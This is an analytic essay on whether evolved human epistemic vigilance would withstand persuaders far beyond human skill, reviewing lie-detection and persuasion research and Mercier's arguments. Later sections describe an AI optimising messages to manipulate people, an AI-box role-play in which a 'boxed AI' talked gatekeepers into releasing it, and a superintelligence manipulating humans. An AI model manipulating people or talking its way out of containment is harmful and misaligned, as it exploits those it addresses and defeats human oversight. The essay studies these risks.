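# Whether evolved vigilance is robust against adversaries far beyond human skill

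## What epistemic vigilance is and which deceivers shaped it

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes people use to judge whether to believe what others tell them. This includes assessing the speaker's knowledge and intentions as well as the claim itself. Psychologists have studied it almost entirely as a defence against other people. It is not yet known whether it would also protect someone against a persuader or deceiver far more skilled than any human, and no experiment has tested it against one.

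Suppose a retired teacher is deciding what to do with her savings, and an adviser who writes to her every day wants her to put them in a fund that will lose her money. If the adviser is an ordinary swindler, she has some protection. The promised return may seem too high, she may wonder what he earns from the sale, and her sister may have heard something about him. Now suppose the adviser has read everything she ever wrote, has tried the same pitch in thousands of wordings on a million other savers, and knows which wording worked on people like her. Such an adviser is an adversary, a persuader or deceiver whose aims conflict with the interests of the person it addresses. Her habits of doubt developed among human swindlers, and it is not obvious how well they would protect her from this adviser.

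### What a vigilant listener checks

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) explains why such habits should exist at all, and much later work starts from its account. Other people are wrong no more often than we are, and they know things we don't. If honest error were the only risk, believing them blindly might be worthwhile. But a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and her best message is whichever one produces it, true or false. Her interests often overlap with the listener's but rarely match them exactly. Listeners who believed everything would therefore gain less from communication, or even lose by it. Since people go on talking and listening, Sperber and colleagues infer that they calibrate their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average. That average covers the speakers people actually meet, so a listener could still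 lose every time to a particular speaker, or to a new kind of speaker.

Some of the checks concern the source. A reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, and either quality can vary with the topic and the occasion. You might trust a friend's opinion of Japanese prints, for example, but not when she is selling one. People also consider an informant's past accuracy and reputation. Because fine calibration takes effort, they often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants judged the trustworthiness of faces after a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This suggests that people look for signs of trustworthiness early, though it doesn't show that they read the signs correctly.

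Other checks concern the content. Plausibility checking means comparing a claim with what one already believes. The more the two conflict, according to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (2019), the more likely the listener is to reject the claim. On Sperber and colleagues' account, this takes almost no extra effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind. Say you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know that medical training takes years, so you have to either revise your belief about Gil or trust Lucy less. Because the check uses only the few beliefs that the sentence brings to mind, it takes little effort but is imperfect.

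According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), a listener can still accept a claim that fails this check if he trusts the adviser or hears a good argument. Argument usually benefits the listener, because he can judge the conclusion on its merits rather than on the speaker's word. But Sperber and colleagues note that a speaker can also use the listener's reliance on coherence to get past his defences. She can remind him of things he already believes but had not connected, and let him draw the conclusion himself. An honest friend does this, but a swindler could do it too, by choosing only reminders that lead to the conclusion he wants.

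Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, later called these mechanisms "open vigilance" to stress that they let people accept good information as well as reject bad. Based on how the mechanisms evolved, he argues that people are harder to influence than most scholars have supposed.

### What people inherit and what they learn

Sperber and colleagues think a disposition to be vigilant probably evolved alongside human communication, since neither would have been much use without the other. Their evidence is indirect, and they describe several of their assumptions as rather speculative. Much of the evidence comes from young children. At 16 months, infants notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly. Two-year-olds contradict statements they think are false, three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and have been right before, and by age four children can predict that a dishonest informant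 will say something untrue. Such early vigilance fits an inherited disposition, but it also fits quick learning by children who spend all day listening to others.

Suspicion of advertising is clearly learned. A child finds out what an advertisement is, then applies to it a much older question about what the speaker stands to gain. Knowledge of particular frauds works in a similar way. *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* (2023) summarises a survey by Junger and colleagues of people who had fallen for a fraud or nearly had. Among those who escaped, knowing about fraud had helped about half of the time, though this figure is rough because it relies on their own accounts. Societies learn too. Courts cross-examine witnesses, universities certify experts and journals send papers to reviewers, and Sperber and colleagues count all of these as institutional forms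 of vigilance.

Learned vigilance can change faster than an inherited disposition, which would need many generations to adjust to a new kind of deceiver. A warning about a new fraud can spread across a country in a week. But learned vigilance depends on someone discovering the deception. The teacher's sister can warn her only about swindlers whose victims noticed the loss and talked about it, and people could not learn from a deceiver skilled enough to stay undiscovered.

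### How well people catch human liars

People are poor at spotting ordinary humans' lies, which would be discouraging if vigilance worked mainly that way. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people each watched or heard one message from each of 16 strangers and said which were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the 292 groups that made such lie-or-truth choices, average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%, though chance variation in small samples accounts for a good deal of that spread.

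Judges leaned towards belief, which the average does not show. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Since they also called 39% of the truths lies, lying raised a speaker's risk of being accused by only about eight percentage points. A superhuman liar with perfect control of voice and face could eliminate that difference, but judges have little other ability to tell lies from truths for him to overcome.

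Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that whether someone is judged to be lying depends more on the liar than on the judge. Some people come across as credible, and participants believed credible-looking liars more often than they believed honest people who looked shifty. A human liar can't change his face and manner much, but an adversary able to choose its manner could always pick a credible one.

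These experiments leave out much of ordinary life. The median message lasted 52 seconds, Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which judge and speaker already knew each other, and barely an eighth of the groups had any special incentive to get the answer right. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) dissent, placing the fault in the question judges are asked. They point out that a mistaken accusation can do harm, and argue from indirect measures that the nonconscious mind may detect lies that people fail to report.

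The communication researcher Timothy Levine doubts that snap judgments reveal a hidden talent for detecting lies. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), he argues that these judgments rest on demeanour, so they succeed when the speakers in a study happen to look as honest as they are and fail when they don't. Most studies use small sets of speakers, so results will come out in both directions. His explanation fits the inconsistent findings better than a hidden talent does, though it too needs larger samples of speakers to confirm it.

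*Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014) outlines a theory that people believe what they hear, without even considering that it might be a lie, unless something triggers doubt. The trigger might be a known motive to deceive, an odd manner, a statement the listener knows to be false, or a warning from somebody else. An experimenter who asks "is this person lying?" has already supplied one. Levine puts real-time detection without any prompt close to zero. His favourite evidence is that participants almost never suspect a research assistant who poses as one of them. Even a warning does little for overall accuracy, because suspicious listeners catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths.

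Levine still considers the default useful, because most people are honest most of the time and checking every statement would be "an unthinkable burden" (*When to believe lies*). It is a sound policy where lies are rare and most do little harm, but a poor one in a correspondence where every message comes from an adversary.

Sperber and colleagues reject default trust, and argued against an earlier version of it supported by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's experiments. Gilbert showed people invented statements about Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that it made no difference to the participants whether those statements were true. When other experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as a claim that a certain man is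 a good father, the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also ask how listeners could recognise when to doubt without already being somewhat vigilant. They compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where we constantly watch other people's paths without noticing that we do.

The dispute matters less for the teacher than it seems, because either way her adviser succeeds by giving her nothing that looks wrong. If Levine is right, the adviser has to avoid triggering her suspicion, and if Sperber and colleagues are right, he has to get past a constant, quiet check.

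### What protects people instead

People catch few lies in the act, yet they manage to trust one another without ruin. *In Trust We Trust* (2022) argues that indiscriminate trust would have invited too much exploitation to last, so something other than spotting lies must protect people. Memories of real lies suggest that this protection comes from discovering lies later. Sánchez and Masip's *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (2020) describes a 2002 study in which students recalled how they had discovered a lie. They had typically discovered it long after it was told, through a third party, physical evidence, a confession, or a conflict with something they already knew.

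In Sánchez and Masip's own group of 70 students, behaviour still came up more often than evidence, even when they described lies they had actually caught. Among those who described a single lie, 81% mentioned some behavioural sign and 73% mentioned context. When the same people said how they believed lies can be detected, all of them named behaviour and only 19% named context. The finding is also limited because no study of this kind can include lies that nobody ever discovered, which are the ones a very good deceiver would tell.

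Experiments support this. *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (Social Science Space, 2015) reports a 2001 study in which students' accuracy at detecting lies rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus, because they knew enough to tell when a story didn't fit. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) accordingly advises ignoring demeanour and judging what the person says against what one knows of the situation. He adds that a message's plausibility depends on the knowledge of whoever is judging it. The teacher would be hard to fool about her old school, but she may have nothing to compare with a claim about an offshore fund's fees, and then she must decide whom to believe.

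At that point, people rely on the speaker's incentives and reputation. *Beware of vested interests* (2020) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments from either a respected member of the community or a corrupt local politician. They were better at noticing that a conclusion did not follow when the politician drew it. Suspecting a speaker's motive seems to make people examine the argument more closely, at least when the motive is known.

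Speakers also have reputations to protect, since cheating people they deal with for years may damage their name and hurt them in the long run. Sperber and colleagues also maintain that most communication is honest at least partly because listeners' vigilance leaves fewer situations in which a speaker would benefit from lying. A listener is therefore protected partly by the speaker's own prudence. However carefully she listens, she loses the part of that protection that depends on reputation if the speaker has no reputation to lose.

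### What "far beyond human skill" would mean

A persuader could surpass every human in several respects, and they put pressure on different checks.

A deceiver who knows what a listener believes can make claims more plausible to that listener. A person may know a spouse thoroughly but a stranger hardly at all. An adversary that knew a stranger's beliefs in detail could choose claims that fit them, and could select true but one-sided facts that lead from the stranger's own premises to the conclusion the adversary wants.

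A swindler holds one conversation at a time, but a system fast enough to hold millions could also fake corroboration, by writing the favourable reviews and playing a second adviser who agrees with the first. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people notice when witnesses have copied one another if the copying is blatant, as it often is face to face, but tend to miss it when a belief has spread through a whole population.

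When a liar fails in a village, people there remember it, so each failed attempt makes the next one harder. An adversary that uses a new name for every attempt avoids this damage to its reputation.

Human listeners are also bad at learning from feedback. Bond and DePaulo note that the psychologist Paul Ekman blames poor lie detection partly on inadequate feedback from errors; people who never learn that they were fooled cannot improve. A persuader that recorded every reply would have the information its listeners lack. Making many attempts with feedback amounts to optimisation, which means searching many possible inputs for the one that best produces a chosen response.

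A system may exceed people in one of these respects but not the others. An experiment in which a machine has a single conversation with a stranger therefore leaves most of them untested, even if the machine wins.

Greater skill is also different from novelty. A case is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the cases that shaped a defence, so the defence may fail even if it has worked before. The term comes from machine learning, where a classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and fail on adversarial images, which an algorithm has altered so that a classifier, or a person, tends to misjudge what they show. A swindler somewhat more fluent than any before him is more skilled but still of a familiar kind. A correspondent with a million disposable identities is novel even if each of its letters is mediocre, because no ancestral listener ever met one.

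Human communication has already moved partly outside the conditions in which vigilance evolved. Sperber and colleagues concede that the mechanisms of vigilance are "not geared to filtering information transmitted on such a large scale" as a whole population, and that undeserved reputations and empty creeds get past them. Vigilance will not necessarily fail in a new case, however. The rule "never send money to someone you could not find again" works just as well against an adversary its inventor never imagined, provided the listener follows it.

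### What would count as a failure

Studies of persuasion and deception measure different things that are easily confused. The most common measure is the persuasive effect, which is the average change in stated attitude compared with a control group, in percentage points on a 0–100 scale. But the teacher's opinion of the fund could rise from 50 to 58 after a conversation because her vigilance worked and she accepted a true and relevant fact.

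A false belief is a plainer failure. She now thinks that the state insures the fund, and it doesn't. To detect false beliefs, a researcher has to ask people directly about claims whose truth is known. But she might hold the belief for years and still leave her money in the bank. Sperber and colleagues remark that people profess many ideas, some passionately, because of the people they share them with, so what she says she believes may be a poor guide to how much she would risk on it.

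The adversary ultimately wants her to make the transfer, an act against her own interest. She might make it because of the false belief, or she might believe nothing false and make it because she was tired, was embarrassed to refuse, or wanted the messages to stop. Checking whether claims are true helps little in the second case. Acting against her own interest is also the hardest failure to identify from outside, because the observer has to know what she would have chosen with full information and time to think. A large gift to a stranger may be the result of a swindle, or it may be what she wanted to do with the money.

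## The case that vigilance holds against any persuader

Hugo Mercier has made the fullest argument that the teacher would be safe even from a very skilled adviser. He thinks that evolution could not have left people easy to manipulate, that people become harder to persuade under pressure, and that most attempts to persuade whole populations have failed. His argument doesn't depend on the teacher being clever or well informed. He explained it at length in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, about his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020).

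### Why receivers don't stay exploited

Mercier starts from an argument about animal signals that the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Sperber and colleagues argue that communication between people lasts only if both sides gain on average, and the argument about signals extends this point to other species. Senders that gained nothing would evolve to stop signaling, and receivers that lost by listening would evolve to ignore the signals, much as cave animals lose their sight.

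Communication can benefit both sides even when they are enemies. Some gazelles stot, or jump high on the spot, when wild dogs are hunting them. A sick or lame gazelle can't do it, so the dogs do well to believe the signal and save their energy. A mother and her foetus share far more interests, yet they fail to communicate, because the foetus gains by taking more than it suits the mother to give and has no honest way to show how much it needs. Each produces large amounts of hormones to counteract the other's, and the mother ends up giving about as much as she would have given anyway.

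In both cases the receiver stops being fooled. Dogs attend to a signal that is hard to fake, and the mother's body in effect ignores one that is easy to fake. If human listeners work the same way, they would learn to stop listening to a better liar, so he would not gain control of them.

But that lesson takes many generations to evolve. The dogs are safe from deception because lame gazelles can't jump, and because dogs fooled by an easy imitation would have gone hungry and left fewer pups. Neither fact would protect them in the first season after someone introduced a mechanical gazelle that could jump. To show that the teacher is protected, Mercier needs a mechanism that works within one listener's lifetime, and he finds it in the way human communication began.

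### From distrust to openness

People naturally picture deception as an arms race, in which liars get better at lying and listeners get better at catching them. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier compares this picture to computer viruses and security software, where a computer that misses an update is defenceless. If vigilance worked like that, a tired listener would revert to being gullible, and a persuader who improved faster than the defences would win.

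Mercier thinks the arms race view gets the starting point wrong. Arms races tend to leave both sides roughly where they were, whereas humans now take in far more information from one another than any other primate does. Judging by the other great apes, our ancestors began by accepting very little. He compares the change to a change of diet. A koala eats only eucalyptus leaves, and refuses even those if they are on a flat surface instead of a branch. Rats and humans will try almost anything that looks edible, which exposes them to poison, so they also need to be much more careful than a koala. On this account, openness and vigilance grew together, and people can be open to more information because they check it.

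The evidence for an ancestral distrust is weaker. Mercier relies a good deal on pointing. Human babies understand it soon after their first birthday, but chimpanzees usually ignore someone who points to help them find something. In the interview, Mercier attributes this to distrust, because chimpanzees live among others they have little reason to trust. In the article he writes only that they "do not get it". If they don't understand the gesture, ignoring it isn't a sign of distrust. Mercier also grants that chimpanzees are not our ancestors and that nobody knows exactly how our ancestors communicated.

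The philosophers Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, propose nearly the opposite history. In their account, perception is almost always accurate, so an early mind lost little by believing whatever it took in. Animals form beliefs about food, rivals and thieves without anything like human language. As communication grew richer and falsehood became a problem, a second, effortful process evolved for rejecting claims. Porot and Mandelbaum agree with Mercier that people can be shrewd, but they think people accept almost anything when that shrewdness fails, whereas Mercier thinks they accept almost nothing.

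### What a tired or distracted listener does

Mercier draws a testable prediction from his account of how vigilance evolved. If something disrupts the newer mechanisms, people should fall back on the older distrust, "becoming not more gullible but more stubborn". If he is right, an adversary would gain nothing by exhausting the teacher with midnight messages.

He supports this with the failure of brainwashing. After the Korean War, 23 American prisoners went to China instead of going home, and *The New York Times* took them as proof that communist brainwashing worked on some people. Mercier points out that about 4,400 Americans had been prisoners, which makes the success rate half a percent. He doubts that even the 23 were converts. They had collaborated in the camps to gain favours and could expect a court martial at home, where one returning prisoner received a ten-year sentence. Subliminal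 advertising has also failed. The famous cinema experiment with a hidden "drink Coke" message never took place, and later experiments found no meaningful influence on behaviour.

These cases show that exhausting people or exposing them to subliminal messages is a poor way to convert them. They show less about a hidden adversary, because the prisoners knew who was talking to them and why.

Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw what they took to be another participant's estimate for each country, and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

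weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Someone who first estimates 60, sees advice of 80 and settles on 65 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. Averaging the two numbers would give it a weight of 0.5. Across the four experiments, participants gave ordinary advice an average weight of only 0.16 to 0.23.

People might discount advice simply because they know the reasons for their own answer and not for the other person's. To test this, the researchers secretly swapped the two on one or two of the questions, so that a participant's earlier answer appeared as advice and a different number appeared as their own answer. Most participants did not notice the swap. They still leaned towards the number labelled as their own, and gave their real answer a weight of only 0.22 to 0.39. In the last experiment they had to respond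 as quickly as possible, which did not make them more willing to take advice.

That is what Mercier would predict, though the pressure was mild. Hurried participants took 5.4 seconds on average instead of 6.3, and the analysis of their group covered just 37 people. It is less comforting that, after the swap, participants defended a number because a screen told them it was theirs. They defended whatever they took to be their own opinion, so an adversary who kept the record of a long correspondence could influence what the teacher thinks her opinion was. He might remind her, for example, that she said in March she was comfortable with some risk.

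Experiments with distraction point the other way. Sperber and colleagues had answered Gilbert's experiment with Hopi words by noting that it made no difference to participants whether those statements were true. That reply applies less easily to another of Gilbert's experiments, which Porot and Mandelbaum cite. Participants read an invented police report in which labels marked some details as false, and then recommended a prison sentence. Despite the labels, distracted participants recommended longer sentences when the false details made the crime look worse, and shorter ones when the false details excused it.

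Repetition has a similar effect. According to Porot and Mandelbaum, people rate a sentence as truer if they have seen it before, even one as silly as "The Earth is a perfect square", and seeing a fake headline once roughly doubles how often people later call it true. Most people may still be unconvinced after that doubling, but if people distrust claims by default, it is not obvious why mere exposure should make a claim more believable. The life-expectancy experiments showed traces of the same effect.

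The results are easier to reconcile than the theories. The people guessing life expectancies had already committed themselves to an answer, so the advice had to change their minds. Readers of the police report had no prior opinion about the invented crime. Pressure may make people stubborn when they already hold a view and credulous when they don't. Mercier comes close to this in Reason when he says that background knowledge directs a listener's first reaction, so people immediately reject the claim that soft soap is edible. If that is right, it would be hard to change an exhausted teacher's mind on subjects she knows, but much easier to mislead her about the fund.

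Strong emotion can also disturb judgement. *Emotions in misinformation studies* found that most people who became angry at a false news item were sceptical and did not accept its claims. This counts against the idea that emotion simply disables vigilance, although some of them may have been angry because they had already recognised the story as false.

Vigilance may work differently for warnings. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* argues that when a message concerns a danger, wrongly ignoring it often does far more harm than wrongly believing it. A well-adapted listener should therefore accept warnings on weaker evidence than she would other claims. If so, a swindler who writes that the bank is about to freeze her account is exploiting a gap in her vigilance that evolved because it was useful.

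### How mass persuasion has fared

Elections provide the best measurements of how hard people are to persuade. In a field experiment, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare them with voters it didn't contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such experiments from the United States and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They then added nine experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

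Campaigns persuaded voters in only two rare circumstances. In the first, they contacted voters long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. In the second, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested unusually heavily in finding voters it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, describe how the canvassing organisation Working America found such voters. It ran early experiments to see which kinds of voters responded, then targeted those voters. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition.

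Working America carried out a slow, crude form of optimisation using human canvassers. The average effect of zero shows that professional persuaders usually fail when they don't know whom they can move. It is much weaker evidence about a persuader that can find out, something a superhuman adversary should be good at.

Voters in a general election are also unusually hard to persuade, because they know the parties and hear from both sides. The teacher hears mainly from her adviser, about a product she had never heard of. Porot and Mandelbaum add that when Mercier argues that fake news is not widespread, he relies entirely on analysis of pro-Trump articles from 2015 and 2016. They point to a study of four countries in the Sahel, where false stories about the French army circulated on WhatsApp. People who used WhatsApp were more hostile to France than people who didn't, and frequent users were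 more hostile than occasional ones. WhatsApp users may differ from other people in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the American results don't hold everywhere.

Mercier accepts that people change their minds. Many people in Western countries have come to accept gay marriage over the past 40 years, and he mentions an experiment in which a 20-minute doorstep conversation about trans rights had a small but discernible effect on attitudes. He thinks people change their minds when someone they have no reason to distrust talks with them, shares experiences and answers their arguments, especially if this happens repeatedly. He told 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to imagine how anyone could do that on a large scale.

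### Mercier's answers about AI

In the same interview, Wiblin asked Mercier about four ways people fear that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could mislead the public. Mercier said he wasn't worried. He added that he knows about misinformation but not much about language models, so he might be underestimating some things.

Mercier argued that propagandists lack attention rather than text, because the internet already holds more than anybody will ever read. He was responding to the fear that AI systems will flood the internet with articles for a single conclusion. Hiring someone to write an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars. Getting people to click on it costs far more, and perhaps one in a hundred of those who click will read to the end. Wiblin suggested that a propagandist could test many versions and keep the best. Mercier answered that this also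 requires readers, because without them there is no feedback.

He thought a supremely eloquent AI would run into the same problem. If it wrote a book more persuasive than any human author's, only a handful of people would read it, and they would probably already have strong views. He agreed with Wiblin's summary of his position, which was that persuasion has a ceiling that may not be far above the most charismatic people alive. He also saw no reason why eloquence should favour liars, since honest journalists could use the same tools.

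Mercier's biggest concession was about messages tailored to one person. He said the philosopher Peter Singer would be "way more persuasive" if he could talk to every reader of his books and answer their objections, and that any advantage AI had would probably come from this kind of tailoring. But people don't have much time for such conversations. A tailored argument is also hard to pass on to friends, and a lot of persuasion spreads that way.

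Wiblin worried most that fake material would become so common that people would give up on telling what is true. Mercier expected them to keep relying on sources with a reputation to lose. He pointed out that people still broadly trust a photograph in *The New York Times*, although it has long been possible to fake photographs. Both men expected that if every such source vanished, people would become stubborn and indifferent rather than be persuaded en masse. Whether people actually respond this way is a separate question.

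Nearly all of these answers concern a public that is barely paying attention, but the teacher reads her adviser's letters every day and replies to them. An adversary who is already in a conversation has the attention that Mercier's propagandist must work to get, and can learn from each reply, as the writer of an unread article can't. Singer doesn't have enough hours to talk to every reader, but a machine would hardly have this limit. The adviser also benefits if the teacher can't easily repeat the argument to her sister, who might spot what is wrong with it. Mercier's point about honest journalists has some force for the news as a whole, but not much for one person with a dishonest correspondent.

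### Whether there is much room above human skill

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect limits on the persuader's skill. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, people may never face a persuader far beyond human skill on the decisions where a failure of vigilance would hurt them most.

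They begin with chess, where human limitations are severe and computers play far better than we do. They think few real-world mental tasks are like that. In many others, much of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning it comes from randomness in the thing itself, and trained people are already near the limit. An election, for example, can turn on events that nobody could foresee. It is less clear that persuasion works this way. The teacher's refusal might depend on her mood that morning, which would be close to random, but it might equally depend on something about her that a human swindler would never learn and a better-informed one would. The prediction could still come true, but the comparison with forecasting doesn't give much reason to expect it.

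Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing on what a test of persuasion should measure. They discuss the study *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only said whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity willingly. Neither result shows that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. AI systems have since beaten skilled human persuaders in some experiments, but each of those results should also be judged by what the participants stood to lose.

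The prediction also comes with an acknowledged uncertainty about how much slack to allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience in persuasion. In fraud, that limitation may not be minor. Some swindles take months of friendly messages, so a human swindler has to choose which people to target. A machine no more eloquent than he is could target all of them at once.

### Whether deception is as rare as Mercier thinks

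Some critics accept that people aren't gullible but still think Mercier underrates deceivers. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, published on an anthropology blog in 2020, argues this using Mercier's own stories. A respectable-looking man once got twenty euros from Mercier for a taxi by claiming to be a hospital doctor who had lost his wallet. Around 1850, Samuel Thompson approached strangers in New York and Philadelphia, pretended to be an old acquaintance, and asked whether they trusted him enough to lend him their watch. Mercier explains that Thompson's victims may not have fully trusted him but were afraid of making a scene.

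The reviewer thinks this explanation suggests that deception must be common, because every society has conventions that people hesitate to break and some people willing to exploit them. The explanation also suggests that checking claims is not enough. A victim may have all the right doubts and still hand over his watch out of politeness, so an adversary who understands manners well could make refusal embarrassing without ever being believed.

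The same review argues that vigilance has made deception more elaborate. It draws on the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who thinks shamanism developed to convince observers that a person can influence important events that nobody controls. Because shamans compete and their audiences are not simply gullible, their performances have to become more impressive. This looks much like the arms race that Mercier rejects, except that it is cultural rather than genetic. A persuader that learned from every attempt could advance this one much faster.

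Porot and Mandelbaum concede that most of what people tell one another is true. They doubt that listeners are on guard by default. They argue that rejecting a claim takes effort, which people tend to make when they feel their beliefs are under attack. Traditions of Conflict similarly argues that people are credulous towards messages that suit their existing views and plans. An adviser who wanted to avoid the teacher's vigilance would therefore do well to start by agreeing with her.

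Mercier accepts that vigilance evolved for a very different environment and leads to mistakes in this one, but he thinks people cope better than one might fear, as they do with modern food. He told 80,000 Hours that the usual mistake is to reject good information. People who distrust vaccines, for instance, have all heard the correct account somewhere and rejected it. He finds this reassuring about persuasion, but stubbornness can also help an adversary. Mercier said of the invasion of Ukraine that the Russian government had mostly succeeded in stopping foreign media from changing Russians' minds, so people kept the views they already had. Similarly, a swindler who already has the teacher's savings doesn't need to convince her of anything new, as long as she keeps dismissing what her sister says.

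## The case that vigilance fails against persuaders unlike those that shaped it

Mercier draws his evidence from human persuaders, and most of his critics dispute how well people cope with them. Someone could accept all his examples, from the failed brainwashing in Korea to the canvassers who changed no votes, and still expect the teacher to lose her savings. If her adviser is unlike anyone in those examples, a good record against ordinary swindlers may not protect her.

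Vigilance could fail in two ways. A nonhuman adviser might search through so many messages that it finds one the listener can't resist. Or it might need no great skill, because it has traits that would be a good reason to trust a person but aren't evidence that the adviser is trustworthy.

### The search argument

Since at least 2018, AI safety researchers have suggested that human minds may share the weakness that adversarial images expose in classifiers. People also learned from a limited range of cases, so perhaps they too fail on unfamiliar inputs, especially if somebody goes looking for the ones that break them. Applied to vigilance, the argument runs like this:

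1. A defence fits only the adversaries that shaped it.
2. Nothing guarantees that it will work against any others.
3. People have tried only a tiny part of all the messages that one person could send another.
4. A stronger optimiser can search the rest.
5. So a strong enough optimiser will find messages that get past the defence.

Vigilance can fail even in people who aren't gullible. A woman who rejects 999,999 bad messages out of a million is vigilant by any ordinary standard, but an adversary that can find the remaining one will persuade her every time. Her safety depends on how hard that message is to find, and it won't harm her if finding it would take longer than the rest of her life.

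The argument also suggests that manipulating someone is easier than protecting them from manipulation. The adviser can measure his success exactly by whether the money arrives. Anyone building a filter to protect the teacher would have to distinguish manipulation from useful advice, and both can use the same facts in the same friendly tone.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest two ways an AI system could become an optimiser of this kind. It could pick up persuasion and deception by imitating people, or develop them through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats the ones that earn a reward. They add that even a system that only imitated people could overtake them, since it can communicate faster and run many copies of itself at once. Each copy could, for example, try a different pitch, and the system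 could then compare the results.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that a new superintelligence would probably depend on human cooperation at first. According to a Spectator article on the book, it might therefore need to manipulate people. The article describes an experiment Yudkowsky ran in 2002, in which a person played an AI locked in a box and had two hours of online chat to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. The gatekeepers knew the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and it had nothing valuable to offer them. At least two opened the box anyway.

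This is a striking result for a persuader with no special powers, and it shows that a warning doesn't always protect the listener. But two successes mean little without the number of failures, and the danger was imaginary. The result also isn't evidence about searching for persuasive messages, because a person typing for two hours can't test many of them.

### Whether a missing guarantee matters

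The first two premises are hard to deny. Evolution can leave a defence weak even against an enemy that is merely rare, since an enemy that few individuals meet has little effect on which of them survive. But a defence may still work without a guarantee. People evolved without writing, and nothing guaranteed that they would be able to audit accounts or check a proof, yet they do both. Image classifiers can fail on pictures that hardly differ from their training images. Human reasoning is probably less brittle, since it has coped with conditions much further from those in which it evolved.

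People can also check a claim with both feeling and reasoning. An argument may look flawless to the teacher and still feel wrong, or an offer may feel right until she does the sums. She can stop when the two disagree, so an adversary has to get past both. This helps less when both are biased in the same direction. If she badly wants the fund's return to be real, that wish will make the offer feel plausible and help her think of reasons to accept it.

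The first two premises do establish that her past success can't settle the matter. Anyone who claims that vigilance will fail must also show that messages capable of defeating it exist and that a persuader could find them.

### Whether there is anything to find

The third premise is true by an enormous margin. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^300 possible 100-word letters. If a hundred billion people had each spoken a hundred million sentences, they would have produced only 10^19 sentences.

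Most of those letters are gibberish, though, and people have never chosen their words at random. Preachers, advertisers and confidence tricksters have been copying what works for thousands of years. Although they have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible messages, they may have tried many of the promising ones.

Even a machine that sent a million letters a second for a century would get through only about 3 × 10^15 of them, a tiny fraction of the possible letters. No persuader can therefore expect to succeed by trying messages blindly, and the fourth premise can be true only if near misses are informative. Suppose that a letter which almost works makes the teacher's reply a little warmer. The adviser can then change a sentence, see whether the next reply is warmer still, and continue from there. But if a letter that almost works had no more effect than a password with one wrong character,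 a million failures would give him no clue about what to try next.

Persuaders must get some partial feedback, since Working America's canvassers could not otherwise have learned which voters to visit. But a step-by-step search may end at a message only slightly better than the best human pitch. A strong optimiser finds the best possible message, or something close to it, but how good that message is depends on the listener. If Mercier is right about a ceiling on persuasion, it may be little better than the messages people have already found.

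The evidence that there is more to learn about how to persuade people comes from AI systems. In his May 2026 post *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, Steinhardt says that the best language models are now as persuasive as people on political issues, and that training them further to persuade makes them more so. He takes this to suggest "headroom". It does suggest some, since training was evidently still finding improvements. But we can't tell from this how much is left, or whether the same gains would appear if the listener had something to lose.

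### How hard it is to pick the right facts

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, turns part of the search premise into mathematics. He studies a persuader who tells no lies and only chooses which facts to mention. The persuader has a set of facts F and wants the listener to believe a claim E. The problem is whether he can pick some selection R from F so that

π(E | R) ≥ p

where π(E | R) is the probability the listener gives to the claim after hearing the selected facts, and p is how sure she has to be.

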